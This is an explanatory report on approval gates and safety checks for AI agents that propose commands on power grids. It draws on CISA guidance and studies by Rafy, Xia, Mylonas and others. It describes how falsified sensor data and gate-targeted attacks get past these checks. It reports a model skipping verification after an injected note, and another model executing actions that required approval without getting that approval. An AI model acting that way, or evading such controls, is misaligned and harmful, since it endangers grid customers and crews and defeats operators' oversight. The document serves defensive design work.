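Suppose the hot transformer will reach its temperature limit in twelve minutes. The load agent proposes moving load off it, but Ruiz already has five requests waiting, and each takes two minutes to review. An approval helps only if

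$$t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{review}} + t_{\text{act}} < T$$

where $T$ is the time left before harm. The queue takes ten minutes and the review two, which leaves no time for the switching. The gate could move urgent requests to the front, but it should calculate the urgency from temperature readings. If agents could declare their own requests urgent, a misled agent could jump the queue.

Many gates treat silence as a refusal, as Jing's does. That default protects a computer's files, but in a substation it leaves the transformer heating up. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a gate that tries out each command on a computer model of the grid. Let $x$ be the present state of the grid, $a$ the proposed command, $\hat{f}(x,a)$ the state the model predicts, and $S$ the set of states that respect every limit. The gate releases a well-formed command only if

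$$\hat{f}(x,a) \in S$$

Otherwise nothing moves, and the gate sends the list of broken limits to a person or to a separately certified controller.

Taken literally, this rule can block a helpful command in an emergency. Suppose a transformer rated at 100 MVA (megavolt-amperes, a measure of electrical load) is carrying 130 MVA. Moving 20 MVA elsewhere would leave it at 110 MVA, which is still over the limit, so the gate would refuse and the load would stay at 130 MVA. An emergency rule could instead allow any command that reduces the worst overload without breaking another limit:

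$$V(\hat{f}(x,a)) < V(x)$$

Here $V$ is the size of the worst overload. The operator would also have to cap the number of customers a command may disconnect, because cutting off a district reduces the overload too. Rafy's test of errors in the grid model left out cases where the grid was already unsafe, so it provides little evidence about emergencies.

Security equipment can also stop a plant at the wrong moment. A digital certificate, which proves a device's identity, expires on a fixed date even if the plant is busy. OT buying guidance on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recommends products that raise an obvious alarm when a certificate expires but let critical processes continue. Similarly, when an agent's task grant expires, it should stop new work but not prevent anyone from returning equipment to a safe state.

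### Controllers that obey any well-formed command

An older industrial controller typically receives a short message with the number of an output and the value to set. If the format is correct, the controller sets the output to that value. It cannot check who sent the message or whether an engineer approved it.

Such equipment is still common. A CISA guide of February 2026, quoted by MeriTalk, found that many operators use old protocols without basic authentication or integrity checks. An attacker on the network can therefore impersonate a device or alter a message on its way to one. Secure versions have existed for more than twenty years. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) reports that CISA interviewed the people who own and run the equipment to find out why operators had not adopted these versions. The barriers included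 cost and, as Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports, the fear that added security would interrupt operations.

For these controllers, the last check must happen in a gateway, a device that controls traffic between two networks. The operator puts the executor in or directly behind the gateway and blocks every other route to the controller. Help Net Security describes a similar method, wrapping, in which a gateway authenticates and secures traffic between parts of a network without replacing the old protocol.

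Wrapping does not protect messages beyond the gateway's coverage. A technician's infected laptop, plugged in on the controller's side, could still open a breaker without approval. Rafy's proof that the gate releases no unsafe command assumes that every command passes through the gate and that the equipment carries out only what the gate releases. An old controller cannot meet the second condition by itself, so the network has to enforce it.

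### Safety systems that work without the agent

Power stations, substations and chemical plants have automatic systems that act when a measurement passes a dangerous level. Examples include protection relays and the pressure trip, which closes a valve before a vessel bursts. Ideally, these systems have their own sensors, logic and means of stopping the equipment, so that a failure in the ordinary controls does not disable them too.

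An agent should have no part in that chain. If it could change a relay's settings, one misleading email might lead it to issue a dangerous command and also remove the protection against it. The same applies to bypasses, which let staff temporarily switch off a trip for testing. The role ceiling should exclude both. A key switch or separate network is better still because it works even if someone sets the ceiling wrongly.

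In their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. They add that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards these environments require, and that humans remain responsible for safety.

The agent's mistakes can still cause harm even with independent protection. A relay that trips to save a transformer may cut off the customers that transformer supplies. Relays also respond only to what they measure, so one that detects fault currents cannot detect that a crew has started work on a line that is switched off.

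### What the guidance says about access and control

The agencies want plants to push data out to AI systems, so that the AI never needs standing access to the OT network. At the substation, the control network would copy temperatures and breaker positions to a location outside the network, and the agent would read them there. An attacker who took over the agent would then have no permanent connection to the equipment.

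That arrangement is simple for an agent that only gives advice. An agent that prepares commands also needs a way to submit them. An engineer can enter them, or a narrow channel can accept structured requests and pass them to the gate. Because the channel is a route into the plant, it should carry nothing but those requests. The outside copy will also lag behind the plant, so the agent can plan from it but the executor needs live readings.

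CISA and its partners also advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, because of both safety and delay. They warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before staff notice them. The guidance does not say how much active control is acceptable, and it is voluntary. It does list several measures that would make such control safer:

- Set safe operating bounds for equipment, and thresholds at which the plant returns to its non-AI controls.
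- Train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading or the sound of a machine.
- Give the AI an identity in the logs that differs from those of people and ordinary machines.
- Add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to the plant's safety and incident procedures.

### Three ways to handle urgent work

If nobody can review a command in time, an engineer can approve a range of commands in advance. For example, the distributor might let the load agent move up to 10 MVA between two lines, at most twice an hour, provided every transformer stays below 95% of its rating. The executor could then act at once on any proposal within those limits. This works best for frequent, reversible adjustments, because engineers can study the limits without time pressure.

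Pre-approved limits encourage people and agents to work right up to them, so they need a cap on the total as well as on each move. Staff may widen the limits after each inconvenient refusal until the agent has a standing permission again. An attacker who knows a limit can falsify measurements so that a dangerous command appears to fall just inside it.

Emergency access covers events that nobody planned for. An engineer declares an emergency and immediately receives wide permissions, which expire after perhaps 30 minutes. The system alerts a supervisor at once, and a different person reviews every action the next day. Engineers could abuse this by declaring an emergency whenever approval is slow. If reviewers routinely excuse this, the normal procedure becomes optional.

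An agent should not be able to declare an emergency, because false sensor data or a forged message could then give it wide permissions. Emergency permissions should go to the engineer, who can still ask the agent for advice. They should not include access to the safety systems. The operator should count how often each person uses emergency access, since frequent use may mean that someone is avoiding review or that the ordinary limits are too tight.

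The third option is to remove the agent from control and return to conventional automation or manual control. CISA and its partners recommend this kind of fallback for every process that uses AI. Conventional controllers follow fixed rules and respond quickly, although they may run the plant less efficiently. An attacker could deliberately trigger the fallback, for instance by flooding the agent with bad data when the simpler controls would perform worst.

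The fallback also depends on people who can still run the plant. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. An operator should schedule regular shifts without the agent and test the fallback under both light and heavy load.

### Where the check gets its facts

All these limits work only if the gate's model of the plant is accurate. In Rafy's main test, on a standard model of a small grid, a random source proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 simulated attacks. The gate released none of them, whereas a filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 through. But the gate and the scoring used the same grid model, so this result shows only that the gate followed its own rules.

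Rafy then tested the gate with an inaccurate model. The gate accepted 5.6% of unsafe commands when the true load at each point differed from the measured load by up to 20%, and 30.1% when the lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed. An outdated equipment rating can therefore remove much of the gate's protection even without an attack.

False measurements are worse. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulated a local network with 26 solar installations. Each request was to let some of them export more power, which raises the voltage, and 1,654 requests would have brought the voltage close to the legal limit. An attacker falsified the data that the solar units reported through their manufacturers' online services. A gate that relied on the same data approved 95% of the unsafe requests, even though it ran a standard test for bad data.

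Xia's remedy uses customers' electricity meters, which the attacker does not control. For each of four meters near the solar units, the gate takes the measured voltage $y_j$, adds the rise $\Delta\hat{v}_j$ that the grid model predicts, and requires

$$y_j + \Delta\hat{v}_j \leq V_{\max}$$

Suppose the limit is 1.050 times the normal voltage and the predicted rise is 0.012. If the falsified data put the present voltage at 1.036, the request appears safe because the voltage would rise only to 1.048. If a meter reads 1.043, the same rise would bring the voltage to 1.055, so the gate rejects the request for exceeding the limit.

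With this check and a small trial of each change before the full one, the gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests. It also refused 22% of safe ones, all of them within 1% of the limit. Simply adding a safety margin worked much less well against an attacker who knew the margin:

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 95% | 3% |
| Shared data, 0.5% margin | 71% | 51% |
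| Shared data, 1% margin | 22% | 100% |
| Independent meters and a small trial | 3% | 22% |

The independent readings must be able to override the suspect data. When Xia instead blended the same four readings into the general estimate of the network's state, the false data outweighed them. With both methods tuned to reject similar shares of safe requests, blending let through 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check.

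Independence also has limits. Attacks designed against the new gate got 20% of unsafe requests past it. Errors in the records also weakened the gate, because the same errors carried over to the meters. When the records listed a solar unit on the wrong one of the network's three phases, the gate approved 12% of unsafe requests, down from 42% with shared data.

Xia also had Claude models decide on the requests without a gate. They often read the meters unprompted, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with falsified data broke the limit. But with an added note that verification was unnecessary, Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. In another experiment, the agents could call the gate as a tool. Haiku did so in 93% of cases and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them, and making the check compulsory did not reduce violations. It did stop all 72 violations by a simple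 program that never called the gate, which suggests that a compulsory check is mainly useful for agents that would otherwise skip it.

These checks are rarely too slow to use. Rafy's gate typically needed 0.18 milliseconds on its small grid. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) reports 12 to 16 milliseconds per request for a control-room assistant tested on a model of the Greek transmission grid. In 1,416 runs across four language models, the assistant's control layer never let an action with side effects run without an operator's approval. Without the layer, one of the models carried out the action in all 45 runs that required approval.

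### Illustration: taking a transformer out of service

The following example is invented. A substation has two transformers, T1 and T2, each rated at 100 MVA. Together they carry 130 MVA, or 65 MVA each. A maintenance agent plans to take T1 out of service so that a crew can repair its cooling fans. For simplicity, assume that the loads add up directly and that T2 would have to carry everything left at the substation:

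$$\text{loading of T2} = \frac{\text{total load}}{100\ \text{MVA}}$$

Ruiz signs a task grant that covers the whole job, including the way back:

| Part of the grant | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Take T1 out of service for fan repairs |
| May read | Loads, temperatures and breaker positions at this substation |
| May propose | Moving up to 40 MVA to neighbouring substations, disconnecting T1 once, reconnecting T1 once |
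| Condition | T2 stays at or below 100% of its rating |
| Expiry | 16:00, except that permission to propose reconnecting T1 lasts until T1 is back in service |

The agent first proposes disconnecting T1 straight away. The gate calculates that T2 would carry 130% of its rating and refuses. The agent then proposes moving 40 MVA to neighbouring substations, and Okafor approves this after checking that they have room. With 90 MVA left, the agent proposes disconnecting T1 again:

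| Time | Event | Total load | T2 alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:02 | Agent proposes disconnecting T1 | 130 MVA | 130% | Gate refuses |
| 13:20 | Agent proposes it again after the transfer | 90 MVA | 90% | Gate asks Okafor |
| 13:24 | Okafor approves | 90 MVA | 90% | Gate issues approval 311 |
| 13:31 | Executor rechecks before acting | 105 MVA | 105% | Executor stops |

Okafor also has to consider that with T1 disconnected, a fault in T2 would cut off the entire 90 MVA, a risk the percentage doesn't reflect. Okafor accepts that risk for the afternoon because the neighbouring substations could pick up most of the load within minutes.

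Approval 311 covers one use of the exact command until 13:40, and it carries a condition on the plant. Besides checking the fingerprint, the executor compares the live total load in MVA, $L(t)$, with T2's rating and proceeds only if

$$\frac{L(t)}{100} \leq 1$$

At 13:31 the command has not changed, so the fingerprints match. But a factory has started its afternoon shift and added 15 MVA. The executor reads 105 MVA from a meter that the agent cannot influence, cancels the approval and writes this entry:

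| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 13:31:08 |
| Grant and approval | Task 58, signed by Ruiz; approval 311, given by Okafor |
| Command | Disconnect T1, fingerprint 8d2f, matches |
| Condition | T2 at or below 100% |
| At approval | 90 MVA, 90% |
| At recheck | 105 MVA, 105%, reading two seconds old |
| Result | Not sent, approval cancelled, Ruiz and Okafor alerted |

If the approval stayed valid, the executor could act as soon as the load dipped to 99 MVA. Cancelling it means the agent has to propose the work again, perhaps after another load transfer or on a day with lower demand.

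An approval for physical equipment therefore has to depend on the state of the plant as well as the command. Mylonas and colleagues' system ties each approval to the user, the session, the tool and its arguments. None of those changed between 13:24 and 13:31, so an approval tied to them alone would still have been valid at 105%. The gate in Xia's later experiment ties each approval to the evidence behind it as well as the exact settings.

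Stopping was safe at 13:31 because both transformers were still in service, each carrying 52.5 MVA. If the load had risen at 13:45, with T1 already disconnected, refusing further commands would have left T2 overloaded. Transformers can usually tolerate a small overload for a limited time, so the engineers would have had time to move more load or reconnect T1. Once the crew has started work, though, reconnecting T1 could kill someone, so the executor must refuse to do it, and the engineers need another plan, such as asking the factory to cut its demand.

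The recheck would not catch every error. If T2's fans had failed, so that it could safely carry only 80 MVA, the approved 90 MVA would have been 112.5% of its capacity. Rafy's 30.1% measures the effect of this kind of mistake. A separate temperature sensor on T2 could reveal it, but only if the condition included temperature.

### Agents in grid operation today

The most advanced public example, at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), handles requests much like this one. CAISO, which also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 500 requests a day to take generating equipment out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that CAISO's agents analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. The agents check the modelling and flag anomalies, and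 human reviewers make the final decision. Khuhro works for OATI, the company that built the system, and the published figures measure its speed, not how many problems it misses.

Other projects keep agents further from the equipment. Duke Energy uses agents to prepare studies of new connections to its grid, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. Conventional simulation software does the calculations and engineers make the decisions. Because this is planning work, engineers have time to find mistakes.

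The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is working with AWS on AI tools for control-room staff. They will test the tools in PNNL's operating centre, using scenarios such as wildfires and cyber attacks. AZoM reports that the project is partly a response to data centres, whose power demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. No person can approve a command that fast, and a language model that takes seconds to answer is also too slow. Conventional automation must handle such changes, within limits that agents and engineers set beforehand.

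The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, is writing common rules for judging when such tools are ready. Its SAFERai.power project will produce templates for documenting risks, an open-source assessment kit, and a risk framework that covers levels of autonomy and guardrails. T&D World lists more than 25 founding members, including NERC and several of the largest US utilities. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

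### When many companies use AI at once

If many companies let AI choose their commands, the grid may end up worse off even when each command is safe on its own. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) explored this in simulations in a RAND working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. The "operators" in their model are companies that generate power and companies that supply it to groups of consumers. The model does not include control-room staff.

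The companies take turns to choose how much power to produce or use. Company $i$ picks option $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{\exp(T\,u_i(a))}{\sum_{a' \in A_i} \exp(T\,u_i(a'))}$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the company's benefit from the option, $A_i$ is the set of options it considers, and a larger $T$ makes it more likely to pick the best one. Poor choices are unlikely but possible. Companies with AI could consider every option, while those without it could consider only options close to their current one.

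When few companies used AI, the grid's overall performance rose steadily. As more companies adopted it, performance fell to a much worse level and stayed there in a growing number of simulations. An AI user's rare mistake could be a huge jump in output or demand, which the next company often could not correct. Companies without AI could make only small moves, so their mistakes were small.

Tapia and colleagues also tested AI that let companies decide faster, stay connected more reliably or pick the best option more often, and none of these caused the slip. When they restricted AI users to options near their current one, performance became stable again, but at a lower level than with a few unrestricted AI users.

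RAND concluded that AI on the grid needs capable human oversight, and that companies should be able to test it in a protected environment first. The simulations give some support to pre-approved limits on how far an agent may move equipment in one step, but they are weak evidence about real grids. The model has no overloaded lines or spreading blackouts and represents AI only as a longer list of options, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on.
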